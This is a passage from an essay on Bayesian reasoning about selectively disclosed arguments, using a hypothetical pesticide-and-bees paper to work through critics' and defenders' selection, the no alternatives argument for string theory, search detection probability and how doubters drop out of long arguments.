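Suppose a toxicologist checks several separate parts of the bee paper. If the claim is true, each part has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault and a 25% chance of containing only a minor one. If the claim is false, the chances are 20% and 50%. Finding only a minor fault in a randomly chosen part would halve the odds that the claim is true. But this toxicologist wants to discredit the paper, has space in a newspaper for one fault, and publishes a minor one, though they would certainly have used a serious one if they had found it.

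The best fault among n parts is minor if none of the parts has a serious fault and at least one has a minor fault. The probability of this is

0.95^n − 0.70^n if the claim is true

0.80^n − 0.30^n if the claim is false

| Parts the critic checked | Likelihood ratio for the claim | A reader who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 3 | 1.06 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 84% |

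The same published fault halves the odds that the claim is true if the toxicologist checked one part of the paper, and nearly doubles them if the toxicologist checked five. A minor fault is evidence against the claim, but a critic who searched the whole paper for something serious and found only a minor fault has, on balance, supported the claim. Yudkowsky makes a similar inference when he says that nobody can fully trust natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. That inference works for a listener who has reason to think those five minutes included the creationists' best arguments.

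In a 2019 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan drew the same lesson as Assadi from a brilliant friend who kept sending him links that offered only weak support for a political movement. If the links stopped, Caplan noted, the friend might have given up on him or might have run out of evidence. Because listeners may suspect the second, both sides of a dispute have a reason to keep arguing forever. Caplan suggested that speakers can avoid this by building a reputation for talking only when they have something new to add.

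Several readers objected. One observed that the same link would raise Caplan's opinion of the movement if a fool sent it and lower it if a genius did. That is odd but correct, and the meaning of the three heads depended on the reporter's rule in the same way. Peter Gerdes made the more serious objection that people almost never make the best case they can for their views, and that what they post on social media has more to do with status and coalitions. He thought there were very good arguments for abortion that hardly anyone used in public, while bad ones were common.

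If Gerdes is right, Caplan's friend was not looking for the best argument, and figures like those in the table would not apply to him. They may fit more closely for a reviewer who writes for a regulator.

### A defender who chooses what to rebut

A defender chooses which objections to answer in public. Suppose all the readers of the bee paper know of one hard objection, that a parasitic mite could have killed the colonies. The group posts a page of replies to its critics that covers the doses, the weather and the funding, but not mites.

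Assume that the group has a good reply to the mite objection with probability 80% if its claim is true and 30% if it is false. (Even if the pesticide is harmless, the mites may be harmless too.) A group with a good reply puts it on the page 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it out, perhaps because it is too technical. A group without a good reply answers only the easy objections, and every group has plenty of those to answer. The probability that the page contains only easy replies is then

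1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 if the claim is true

1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73 if the claim is false

The likelihood ratio is 0.28 / 0.73, or 0.38, so a reader who gave the claim a 50% chance should lower that to 28% after reading the page, even if every reply on it is correct. A good reply about the mites would have raised the same reader's estimate to 73%.

The size of the effect depends mostly on how likely the group was to show a good reply if it had one:

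| Chance that a group with a good reply would show it | Likelihood ratio of a page of easy replies | A reader who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.29 | 22% |
| 90% | 0.38 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 41% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 49% |
| 0% | 1 | 50% |

The bottom row describes a group that answers whatever objections it receives and has never heard of the mite objection. Readers often cannot tell such a group from one that has heard the objection and has no answer, which is Dye's problem again. They can put the objection to the group in public. After that, the group can no longer claim not to have heard it, and continued silence about mites moves the reader towards the upper rows. The calculation also assumes that readers can recognise a good reply, since otherwise a group without one could just as well post a bad reply.

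It also matters whether readers know that a hard objection exists. Suppose they have never heard of mites and are unsure whether there is any hard objection. If the chance of one is 40% for a true claim and 90% for a false one, a page of easy replies has a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.71 if the claim is true and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.76 if it is false. The reader's confidence in the claim should drop only to 48%. If true claims attract a hard objection just 20% of the time, the page is slight evidence for the claim, and confidence should be 53%. A group may be showing only easy refutations because nobody has given it anything difficult to refute. A reader should therefore be able to name the missing objection before holding such a page against the group.

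### Private trials and selected samples

A defender can also look for favourable evidence in private. The bee group might publicly appoint an independent reviewer and promise to print the result, then quietly ask other reviewers and print only their favourable reports. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a speaker who commits to one public experiment, may then run more in private, and can hide the private results but not fake them. Only the speaker knows how many extra experiments are possible.

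In their example, the audience takes action 0 if it thinks the good state is less than one-third likely, action 3 if it thinks the good state is more than two-thirds likely, and action 2 in between. The speaker always wants a higher action. If the public experiment leaves the audience at 50%, the speaker can run a private experiment that reveals the state, and publish the result only if it is good. If the audience didn't expect this, the action would rise from 2 to 3 in the good state and stay at 2 in the bad one. But an audience that expects it will read silence as bad news, and the speaker can end up worse off than one who could promise not to run private experiments.

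The theorem applies when the speaker and the audience both want higher actions in a regular way, so that better news always leads to a higher action. If the best public experiment never leaves the audience with a belief that tempts the speaker to run more experiments, the speaker can do as well as with a binding promise, whatever the audience thinks about hidden experiments. Otherwise, the speaker does worse for some range of audience beliefs about how many hidden experiments there are, including beliefs that many different numbers are about equally likely.

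The problem disappears when the audience knows the exact number. A speaker who could have run five extra experiments can run five uninformative ones and publish them all to prove that nothing is missing. If a journal announced that it had forwarded exactly twenty letters to the bee group, the group could do much the same by printing all twenty. The work by Dai and colleagues therefore gives honest defenders a selfish reason to want a public count of the objections they have received.

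Selection can even help an audience that knows about it. Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen studied this in *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021), where an evaluator has to accept or reject something based on a researcher's result. *Discussion of "Strategic Sample Selection"* (Kirkegaard, 2017), which worked from a draft, describes a set-up in which the truth takes one of two values and the result is the truth plus noise. The evaluator may see a random result or one that the researcher has selected, for instance by giving a new treatment to the healthiest patients.

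Whether selection helps depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten results will be about 15 points too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 5.9. An evaluator who knows that it is the best of ten can subtract the 15 points and get a more precise measurement than a random result would give. If the noise has a long upper tail, as in an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the best of ten varies more than a random result, with a standard deviation of 12.4. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, selection always helps if the reverse hazard rate is log-supermodular and always hurts if it is log-submodular. This rate is the density of results at a given value divided by the probability of a lower one. Where noise is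 simply added to the truth, selection always helps if the logarithm of the rate curves downwards and always hurts if it curves upwards.

The evaluator in the bell-curve example has to know that the researcher chose from ten results. An evaluator who mistakes the best of ten for a random result will be off by 15 points.

### When both sides choose

Courts let two biased parties choose the evidence, on the theory that at least one side will have a motive to present each piece. In his follow-up, Yudkowsky judges that with two boxes, two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer, but that many real questions have more than two sides. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave the theory a formal basis in 1986. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the audience will learn the true state of the world if, in every possible state, some speaker wants that state known. The bee group publishes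 whatever helps its claim and its critics publish whatever hurts it, so anything that either side knows and can prove becomes public.

Rival speakers may also search harder. In "Advocates" (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole consider investigators whose reward can depend only on the final decision. A single investigator told to look for arguments on both sides has a poor incentive to search, because an argument for and an argument against can cancel out and leave the decision the same as if the investigator had found nothing. Two advocates who each gain if the decision goes their way both have a reason to keep looking. The argument is weaker where an employer can reward careful work directly, as a university might.

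These results are reassuring about what two sides will bring out, but less informative about an audience that takes the arguments at face value. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) want a program that can turn any set of arguments into a best guess about a mathematical quantity, without assuming anything about who chose the arguments. In an appendix, they consider how such a program would cope with cherry-picking. The quantity is a long sum, each argument reveals one term, and the program treats every unseen term as zero on average.

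True arguments can make the program's guess worse. Suppose the sum has three terms, one equal to +1 and two equal to −1, so the total is −1. The program's initial guess is 0. If someone reveals only the +1 term, the guess moves to +1, which is further from the truth.

Adding an opponent does not always help. Suppose a sum has 300 terms, 100 equal to +2 and 200 equal to −1, so the total is zero. One debater wants the program to guess high and reveals a +2 on each turn, while the other reveals a −1. After fifty turns each, the program's estimate is +50, and after a hundred it is +100. The first debater then runs out, and the second needs another hundred turns to bring the estimate back to zero. The first debater has fewer arguments, but each moves the estimate twice as far, so equal turns favour that side.

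In Christiano and colleagues' version, the sum never ends and the estimate never comes back. Each term has a one-third chance of being +2 and a two-thirds chance of being −1, and the term in position x is divided by x^s, where s lies between 1/2 and 1. The sum almost certainly has a finite value. But the k-th +2 is at about position 3k and the k-th −1 at about position 3k/2, so the k-th pair of turns adds roughly

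2 / (3k)^s − 1 / (3k/2)^s = (2 − 2^s) / (3k)^s

This is always positive, and because s is below 1, the additions grow without limit, so the debate drives the estimate to infinity. Knowing that the answer lies within fixed bounds does not help in general. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1, and show that however many arguments the program has seen, further true ones can push its estimate close to either bound.

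They conclude that making a robust estimate requires beliefs about how the arguments were chosen. For example, if a debater picked an argument to push the estimate as high as possible, the program should account for the debater having found nothing stronger. They still think their project is worthwhile, because the problem seems to affect only badly behaved quantities and does not arise when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments.

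This is compatible with Milgrom and Roberts, whose audience does draw conclusions from what each side leaves out. Someone who knew that the +2s were half as common as the −1s, and that each debater revealed only helpful terms, would expect the estimate to rise by one point with each pair of turns and would ignore the rise.

Four years later, Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, found the same distortion and a rule that can remove it. In their model, the audience averages whatever it sees. Laboratory experiments suggest that real audiences do correct for selection, but too little. Two opposed advocates each hold a large pool of observations from the same population, in which one in five is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true mean is 5. If one side shows only 9s and the other shows the same number of 4s, the audience estimates the mean at 6.5.

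Now suppose an organiser gives every observation its own slot before anyone knows its value, with equal space for both sides overall. An advocate who withholds an observation cannot use its slot for another. The advocate for a high figure can then fill only a fifth of their slots, while the opponent can fill four fifths. The audience sees one 9 for every four 4s and arrives at an estimate of 5. If advocates can move their unused space to the observations they like, the estimate returns to 6.5, because the rarity of the 9s no longer limits how much space they get.

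Giving critics and defenders equal space produces the right answer when both sides draw on the same kind of evidence. If their evidence differs, the side whose favourable observations depart further from the truth on average should get less than half the space. Dividing the space correctly removes the bias in large pools, but the average is still less precise than if both sides had disclosed everything.

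A televised debate that gives each side ten minutes for its best points is like the arrangement that ends at 6.5. A register that lists every bee trial before it begins, and shows a gap where a result is missing, is like the one that ends at 5. Such a register is harder to build for objections, because nobody can list an argument before someone has thought of it.

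## What follows when no good counterargument has been found

Without a list of every possible objection, a group can usually say only that it has not come across a strong one. The earlier calculations used the number of critics who had tried and failed, but a community seldom knows how many people tried. It knows that years have passed and that none of the objections it received held up. Philosophers of physics have studied in some detail what follows when a search finds nothing, because some physicists use such a search to defend a theory that nobody can yet test.

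### The no alternatives argument

String theory replaces the point particles of ordinary physics with tiny vibrating strings, and its supporters hope it will describe gravity and the other forces together. A direct test would need energies far beyond what any laboratory can produce. Many of the physicists who work on the theory are confident in it anyway, partly because, in their view, decades of effort have produced nothing else that does the same job. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) asked whether the failure to find a rival can itself be evidence for a theory.

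Dawid and colleagues connect string theory to the failed search for its rivals through the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. The link is indirect because string theory makes no prediction about whether physicists will find rivals to it. An alternative has to meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the same data and make its own predictions about future experiments. A theory that differs only in the value of one parameter does not count. If few alternatives exist, scientists are less likely to have found one, and the theory they did find is more likely to be right, since they have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory from several that fit the data.

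Let H be the claim that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, and let F be the observation that nobody has found an alternative. Write y_i for the probability that exactly i alternatives exist, h_i for the probability of H in that case, and f_i for the probability of F in that case. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, reduce the argument to four conditions:

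1. Nobody is certain how many alternatives there are, so every y_i is below 1.
2. h_i falls as i grows, or at least never rises.
3. f_i falls as i grows, or at least never rises.
4. For someone who knew the number of alternatives, F would say nothing further about H.

The theorem is that F then raises the probability of H, provided that at least two of the numbers that might be correct differ in both h and f. Condition 4 allows the probability of H and F together to be written as the sum of y_i h_i f_i, and some rearranging gives

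P(H and F) − P(H) P(F) = the sum, over all pairs i < k, of y_i y_k (h_i − h_k)(f_i − f_k)

The left side is positive exactly when F supports H. Conditions 2 and 3 ensure that neither bracket on the right is ever negative, so no pair contributes a negative amount to the sum, and the proviso ensures that at least one pair contributes a positive amount. The result still holds if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as the reader is not certain that there are.

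The original version has one more variable, the difficulty of the problem, which also covers the scientists' cleverness and resources. Difficulty affects whether anyone finds an alternative, but Dawid and colleagues assume it is independent of the number of alternatives.

### Missing arguments

Eva and Hartmann apply the same proof to arguments. Their example comes from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who took the lack of a good argument for God's existence as a good argument against it. F now means "I have not found a good argument for H", and i is the number of good arguments for H that exist. More good arguments make H more probable, which reverses condition 2, so F lowers the probability of H. In a footnote they observe that failing to find a good argument against H likewise raises the probability of H, because an argument against H is an argument for its negation.

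They also point out that this reasoning can be abused by counting the lack of good arguments on only one side, which they call "selective epistemic vision". An atheist can cite the lack of good arguments for God, and a believer can cite the lack of good arguments against. Suppose the bee group has searched hard for strong objections to its paper and found none, which multiplies the odds on its claim by 4. If it has also searched for new evidence that the pesticide kills bees and found none, and that divides the odds by 4, the odds return to their original value (assuming the two searches were independent). A group that records failed objections but not its own failed attempts to find more support will not notice the second failure.

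Eva and Hartmann allow an exception where there is no evidence to look for on the other side. Hanson thought that a "proof" that green goblins do not exist is normally just the lack of any good reason to think they do. The exception rarely applies to a research community, since most disputed empirical claims could have evidence on either side.

### The detection probability

Now let i be the number of strong objections to the bee paper that exist. Suppose there are none with probability 0.4, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.3. The claim has a 90% chance of being right if there are none, 40% if there is one and 10% if there are two. Before anyone looks, its probability is

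0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.51

The detection probability is the chance that a strong objection, if it exists, would have been found and heard by now. Say that it is 0.8 for each objection separately. The group then hears of none with certainty if there are none, with probability 0.2 if there is one and with probability 0.04 if there are two. After an empty search, the claim's probability is

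(0.4 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.04) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.04) = 0.385 / 0.472 ≈ 0.82

With a detection probability of 0.1, the same calculation gives only 54%.

| Detection probability | Claim if nobody finds a strong objection | Claim if somebody finds at least one | Expected number of strong objections after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 25% | 0 |
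| 80% | 82% | 24% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 68% | 22% | 0.48 |
| 10% | 54% | 20% | 0.83 |
| 0% | 51% | – | 0.90 |

When a search finds no strong objection, how much that should raise confidence depends almost entirely on how good the search was, whereas finding one lowers confidence by about the same amount whether the search was good or bad. Even a perfect search that finds nothing cannot raise confidence in this claim above 90%, because a false claim may have no strong objection to find.

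A filter makes the absence of strong objections weaker evidence by lowering the detection probability. Suppose toxicologists would find each strong objection with probability 0.8, but whoever opens the group's mail passes on only one strong letter in eight. The detection probability is then 0.1, so the group should be 54% confident when it thinks 82% is justified.

This formula does not include weak objections, so twenty refuted letters count as "no strong objection found", just as no letters would. Weak objections matter only as evidence about the search. They are a reason to set the detection probability high if they come in careful letters from toxicologists, but not if they come from confused newspaper readers.

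A group rarely knows its detection probability, and an empty search is also evidence about what that probability is. Suppose the bee group thinks 0.8 and 0.1 equally likely. Its confidence in the claim should then be 63%, which is below 68%, the midpoint of the 82% and 54% that those two values would give. The midpoint is too high because a poor search comes back empty more often than a good one, so the empty result raises the probability that the search was poor from 50% to 66%. In this example, the empty search supports the idea that the group searched poorly more than it supports the claim. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that theories face the same problem, since failure to find an alternative may confirm that the problem is too hard for current science more than it confirms the theory.

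Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, goes further and concedes that the argument cannot be shown to carry significant weight by itself, since scientists may "not have been diligent or clever enough". He thinks a track record can provide the missing support. If theories with no known rivals have usually passed later tests, a lack of cleverness would not explain that record, but a real shortage of alternatives would. His strongest case is the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass in the standard model of particle physics. Physicists could see no other way to account for the data, and partly for that reason they trusted the mechanism for decades before experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012.

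The equivalent check for objections would be to take past claims in the same field that turned out to be false and count how often someone published the decisive objection within, say, five years. A detection probability of 0.8 is reasonable if this happened for sixteen of twenty such claims, but not if it happened for only two. This estimate will still tend to be too high, because the sample leaves out false claims whose faults have never been found.

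### When belief steers the search

Strong objections can take years to find. Suppose each strong objection to the bee paper has a 20% chance of coming to light in any year in which people are looking. With the same starting figures, one year of searching without finding a strong objection raises the probability of the claim from 51% to 57%. Five such years raise it to 76%, and ten to 86%. But if the critics decide after the first year that the matter is settled and move on to other pesticides, the next nine years add no evidence. The probability should stay at 57%, but anyone who counts all ten years as years of searching will put it at 86%.

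The model still holds in this case if readers know when the search stopped, but it fails when effort depends on how many objections there are to find. Suppose members of the group can sense when a line of questioning will go badly. If there is one strong objection, they search normally and have an 80% chance of finding it. If there are two, they grow uneasy and avoid the subject, and each objection has only a 5% chance of being found. An empty search is then more probable with two strong objections (90%) than with one (20%), which violates condition 3, and it raises the claim's probability only to 56%. With other starting figures, an empty search can even make the claim less probable. If the chances of zero, one and two strong objections were 10%, 60% and 30%, an empty search would lower the claim's probability from 36% to 34%.

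Condition 4 can fail too. If people stopped looking for counterarguments because they had privately seen good evidence for the claim, the lack of objections is partly a sign of that evidence. A reader who already knows about the evidence should not count it again when considering the lack of objections.

Dawid mentions that a young physicist may choose the most popular theory because it offers the best job prospects. That leaves fewer physicists looking for rivals, and the shortage of rivals then makes the popular theory look stronger. Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, accept that failing to find an alternative is informative only if scientists have really tried to explore the possibilities. They add that physicists may have to change how they work to meet that condition, because they do not commonly set out to multiply theories. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical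 Confirmation*, replies to critics that taking this kind of evidence seriously is a reason to pursue rival research programmes rather than suppress them. That seems right, and it applies to objections as well. A group that wants credit for having no strong critics should pay people to look for strong criticisms, or at least make it easy for them to do so.

### Does the number of alternatives matter?

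In *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, van Basshuysen (2015) challenges the assumption that fewer alternatives make a theory more probable. He sees two ways to defend it. One is to say that scientists are more likely to pick the right theory when there are fewer to pick from, but this treats scientists' choice of a theory as evidence for it, which is the kind of non-empirical evidence in dispute. The other is to give every possible theory an equal chance, as if theories were lottery tickets. An empiricist who rejects both will find that Dawid et al.'s proof begs the question.

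Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. Ten rival hypotheses each have a 10% chance of being true, and a background assumption follows from the first five but is false on the others. If the first hypothesis is ruled out, Bayes' rule raises each of the remaining nine to about 11%, but the probability of the background assumption drops from 50% to 44%. He thinks a rational person should treat this drop as further evidence. Doing so lowers hypotheses two to five to 9.9%, which is less than their original 10% even though they have fewer rivals.

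The counterexample does not work. The background assumption became less probable only because the first hypothesis was ruled out, so adjusting for that drop again counts the same evidence twice, and the final probabilities add up to slightly more than 100%. His general point still holds. Counting rivals ignores which rivals they are, and the discovery that rules out one theory may also make related ones less likely.

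Neither complaint weakens the version about objections much. That version assumes that a claim facing two objections nobody can answer is less likely to be true than a claim facing none. This assumption is hardly controversial, and it doesn't depend on a lottery.

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, raises a different problem. The theorem guarantees that finding no alternative raises a theory's probability, but the increase may be negligible, and so of no use to anyone defending string theory. The bee example illustrates this. Suppose a reader is initially 90% sure that there are two strong objections, with an 8% chance of one and a 2% chance of none, and gives the claim a probability of 14%. After a search that had a detection probability of 0.1 and found nothing, the reader should raise that probability only to 14.6%, even though every condition of the theorem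 holds.

Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, answers that in a successful research field, people can plausibly assume the starting probabilities needed for a substantial effect. With a detection probability of 0.8, the sceptical reader would go from 14% to 39%. So Menon is right about what the theorem proves, and Dawid may be right about particular fields, but someone has to make the case for each field from its record. Dardashti and Hartmann add that even slight evidence can be reason enough to keep working on a theory. That is a fair point about how to spend one's time, but it is little help to a reader who wants to know whether the theory is true.

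Menon also rejects the analogy between missing theories and missing arguments. They do differ, because rival theories exclude one another and objections do not. But the proof uses only the four conditions, so it applies in any case where they hold.

### The only game in town

Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, disputes that string theory lacks alternatives. He works on loop quantum gravity, a rival attempt at a quantum theory of gravity, and its supporters also call their theory the only game in town. Each camp is right given its own assumptions. Rovelli argues that any theory, correct or not, has no alternatives if one assumes enough, and that the assumptions may be false.

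Wolf (2023) spells out the assumptions behind the argument for string theory in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*. If the principles behind the standard model of particle physics hold down to the smallest scales, there are good reasons to think strings are the only way to bring in gravity. If some of those principles need changing, or if unknown ones take over at those scales, the argument loses its force. Wolf thinks it is too early to make the same kind of argument for cosmic inflation, the theory that the universe expanded enormously in its first moments, because physicists are still assessing the alternatives.

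In the formal argument, these assumptions are among the constraints an alternative must meet. Tightening the constraints reduces the number of alternatives on paper but doesn't make the theory true. A research community can similarly reduce the number of objections it recognizes by restricting what counts as one. If the bee group treats any objection to its choice of laboratory doses as a misunderstanding of the project, critics may have found the strongest objection long ago, and the group will still sincerely say that it has never heard a good one. The detection probability for that objection is zero, however many critics write in. The equivalent of Rovelli's question is whether "no good objections" means none at all or none from people who already share the group's premises.

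The physicists also argued about the word "confirm". Philosophers who use Bayes' rule say that evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all. Physicists mostly keep the word for established theories, and Rovelli complains that some string theorists were delighted to hear that their theory had plenty of confirmation. Dardashti and Hartmann reply that he has confused confirmation with acceptance. Evidence that raises a theory's probability from 1% to 5% confirms it, but nobody should accept a theory at 5%. Dawid agrees that non-empirical evidence has never settled a question in any science.

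Rovelli also points out that string theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find a family of new particles, called supersymmetric particles, and it did not. By conservation of expected evidence, this has to lower confidence in the theory. Yet Joe Polchinski, a leading string theorist, put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%. Rovelli takes this as a sign of how hard people find it to give up a theory they have spent their lives on. Any estimate of that probability has to take into account both the lack of rival theories and the failed predictions.

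Most scientists are careful about claiming that a theory has no alternative. According to *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), cautious researchers seldom say this, and instead call the theory the best available or, with some disappointment, the only option left. Researchers can be similarly modest about critics by writing, "The best objection we have seen is this one, and here is why we think it fails." This also lets a reader who knows a better objection say so.

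### Bears, tests and weapons inspectors

Others have reached a similar conclusion without counting alternatives. Logicians traditionally treated "nobody has proved it false, so it is true" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued that such arguments can be strong or weak like any other, and used Bayes' rule to measure their strength. Eva and Hartmann report that Hahn and Oaksford also found in experiments that people commonly accept arguments of this form.

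A well-known motto has it that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used it in 2002 when United Nations inspectors had not found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that under modest conditions the motto is false. Suppose bear tracks are more likely to appear outside a cabin if a bear has visited than if none has. Then looking for tracks and seeing none must lower the probability of a visit, for anyone who was not already certain. (The philosopher Elliott Sober applied similar reasoning to gaps in the fossil record.)

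Seeing no tracks is evidence against a bear only if the person in the cabin has looked, since someone who never goes outside will see none whether or not there was a bear. The person also has to use everything they know. Stephens imagines sharing the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally likely with or without a bear, so it isn't evidence either way. The colleague with the drawer had the same effect on the letters.

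Stephens suspects that classical statistics accounts for some of the motto's appeal. A small trial that finds no significant difference between a drug and a placebo has not shown that they are equally good, because it might well have missed a real difference. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Power matters in the same way for a search that finds no objections, which is weak evidence that none exist unless the search was likely to find them.

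Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, made this requirement central to her account of evidence in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). On her view, passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that it would very probably have exposed any faults in the claim. In the bee example, if the claim is false, a search with a detection probability of 0.8 has an 82% chance of turning up a strong objection, while a search with a detection probability of 0.1 has a 14% chance. A Bayesian reader still gives the claim three percentage points of credit when the weaker search finds nothing. By Mayo's standard, that search was not a severe test, and the group should not cite the result as support. Her rule is safer in public debate, where people can easily add up small credits from many weak searches. A Bayesian can legitimately do so only to the extent that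 the searches are independent.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most people have not searched for objections themselves but rely on others to do it. They reason that if the pesticide claim had a fatal flaw, they would have heard about it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studied this inference in "If that were true I would have heard about it by now". *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, in the journal Synthese, presents his account, in which the inference's reliability depends on "epistemic coverage", roughly how well a person's community monitors the subject and passes on what it learns.

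For a reader of the bee paper, good coverage requires four things. Someone competent has to be examining claims of this kind, they have to be able to recognise a fatal flaw, they have to have had enough time to find it and write it up, and what they write has to reach the reader. If each step has an 80% chance of success given the ones before it, the detection probability is 0.8^4, or about 0.41, and hearing no counterargument raises the claim's probability from 51% to 65%. That is less than half the increase that a single 80% step would give.

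The steps also fail for different reasons. A famous result in a crowded field may have plenty of examiners and time, but a reader who follows only the group's own newsletter will still hear none of the objections. A technical appendix that three people have opened has too few examiners, and better newsletters won't fix that. Sometimes the person who thought of an objection never wrote it down.

People are used to judging coverage in daily life. Someone who has heard nothing about an earthquake in their own city this morning can be sure there wasn't one. But if they have heard nothing about a mistake in the eleventh table of a paper on bees, they have almost no evidence about whether the table contains one.

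## How doubters drop out before they write

A toxicologist who reads two pages of the bee paper, finds the argument weak and puts it down will probably never tell the group why. The economist Philip Trammell described what happens to a community when many of its doubters leave this way. Noosphere89 (2025) quotes his model at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a LessWrong post with the same title as Trammell's own.

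In Trammell's model, people hear the arguments for an unusual claim in rounds. Each listener judges a round's strength with a random error that averages zero. Listeners who find the first round too weak leave. The others say what still seems wrong, and a believer answers with a second round. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening believe the claim, because only people who happened to find the early rounds persuasive heard the later ones. Trammell says that if someone picked people at random and made them hear every round, most would remain unconvinced.

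Trammell finds the effect more disturbing when the argument is a long chain of steps that each seem plausible. Suppose the bee paper's argument has five steps, from how much pesticide reaches the flowers to whether a colony can replace the bees it loses. A thousand people start reading, and at each step 30% of the remaining readers reject that step and stop reading.

| Step | Readers who reach it | Readers who reject it and leave | Share of those reaching it who end up believing the claim |
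|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 17% |
| 2 | 700 | 210 | 24% |
| 3 | 490 | 147 | 34% |
| 4 | 343 | 103 | 49% |
| 5 | 240 | 72 | 70% |

Only 168 readers, about 17%, accept the whole argument, and the sceptics outnumber them by five to one. Yet each sceptic dropped out at a step that 70% of the readers who considered it accepted. Believers can therefore truthfully tell any sceptic that most readers who considered the disputed step accepted it, and that most who reached the last step accepted the whole argument.

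The believers could say all this whether or not the pesticide kills bees. Suppose each step loses 30% of readers if the claim is false, but only 20% if it is true. About a third of readers accept all five steps if the claim is true, compared with 17% if it is false, so a randomly chosen reader's agreement favours the claim by almost 2 to 1. But a reader who has reached the fifth step accepts it 80% of the time if the claim is true and 70% if it is false, a ratio of only 1.14. Believers who consult only people who know the argument well therefore learn much less from each agreement than they would by asking everyone who started reading.

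The model does not show that the sceptics are right, either. Someone who left at the second step may have misread it, and a later round might have cleared up the mistake. But the group has lost the objections those people would have made to later steps. If all thousand had read to the end and rejected steps at the same rate, the fifth step would have drawn 300 objections instead of 72.

The loss is worse if the best critics are also the most likely to reject a step and stop reading. Suppose the paper's real fault is in the fifth step, and ten of the thousand readers are specialists who would recognise it. The chance that at least one of them reaches that step is 94% if they drop out at the same rate as everybody else, but 23% if each has a 60% chance of dropping out at each of the four earlier steps.

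Noosphere89 adds that in some fields a few people are far more able than the rest. A small group of believers may then contain the only people who can follow the argument, or it may just be those left after everyone else has gone, and an outsider will struggle to tell which. Raemon, a commenter, thought that reading the critics helps, and had become more convinced that AI is dangerous partly because the critics' replies seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that this was evidence, but thought the selection effect was so strong that arguments can provide only a limited amount. Reading the critics also reveals little about doubters who never wrote.

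### A bad first step

A poor opening can reduce the number of objections to the rest of an argument. 1a3orn, a commentator whom Noosphere89 quotes, pointed out that a movement will meet fewer objections later if its early stages are worse. Suppose the bee paper's first step is so weak, or its author so rude, that 80% of readers leave there instead of 30%. The remaining four steps then draw 152 objections instead of 532, although they are as strong as before.

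1a3orn compares the loss of doubters to advance-fee scams, in which an obviously dubious story puts off people who would never have paid. In a belief system, nobody has to plan this. Groups with a few absurd beliefs or an abrasive leader may last longer because fewer people stay to refute their other beliefs, and the leader can then boast that nobody has an answer. This seems plausible, but 1a3orn offers no measurements, and some readers will finish a paper because its author has insulted them.

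Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, suggested that people may sample all the arguments at different rates and get fed up with the whole thing instead of one step. Steiner thought this made little difference. It may have little effect on who stays, but it changes what the people who leave can say. A reader who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the whole claim only a 33% chance. This reader thinks the claim is probably false but rejects no single step, so a group that collects objections step by step will have nothing to write down.

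### Honest people who stop exchanging arguments

Doubters who stay may also fail to convey all their reasons. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) introduces NormAN, a simulation framework for studying how arguments travel through a group. The user picks a network of related facts, such as one linking lung cancer to smoking and X-ray results, and chooses one fact as the disputed hypothesis. The program sets the hypothesis to true or false, then generates the evidence with the probabilities that apply in that case.

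The simulated people, or agents, reason better than any real group. They know the correct probabilities, update by Bayes' rule and never count the same piece of evidence twice. Two agents disagree only when they have different evidence. On each turn, an agent may look for new evidence and may pass one piece to its neighbours.

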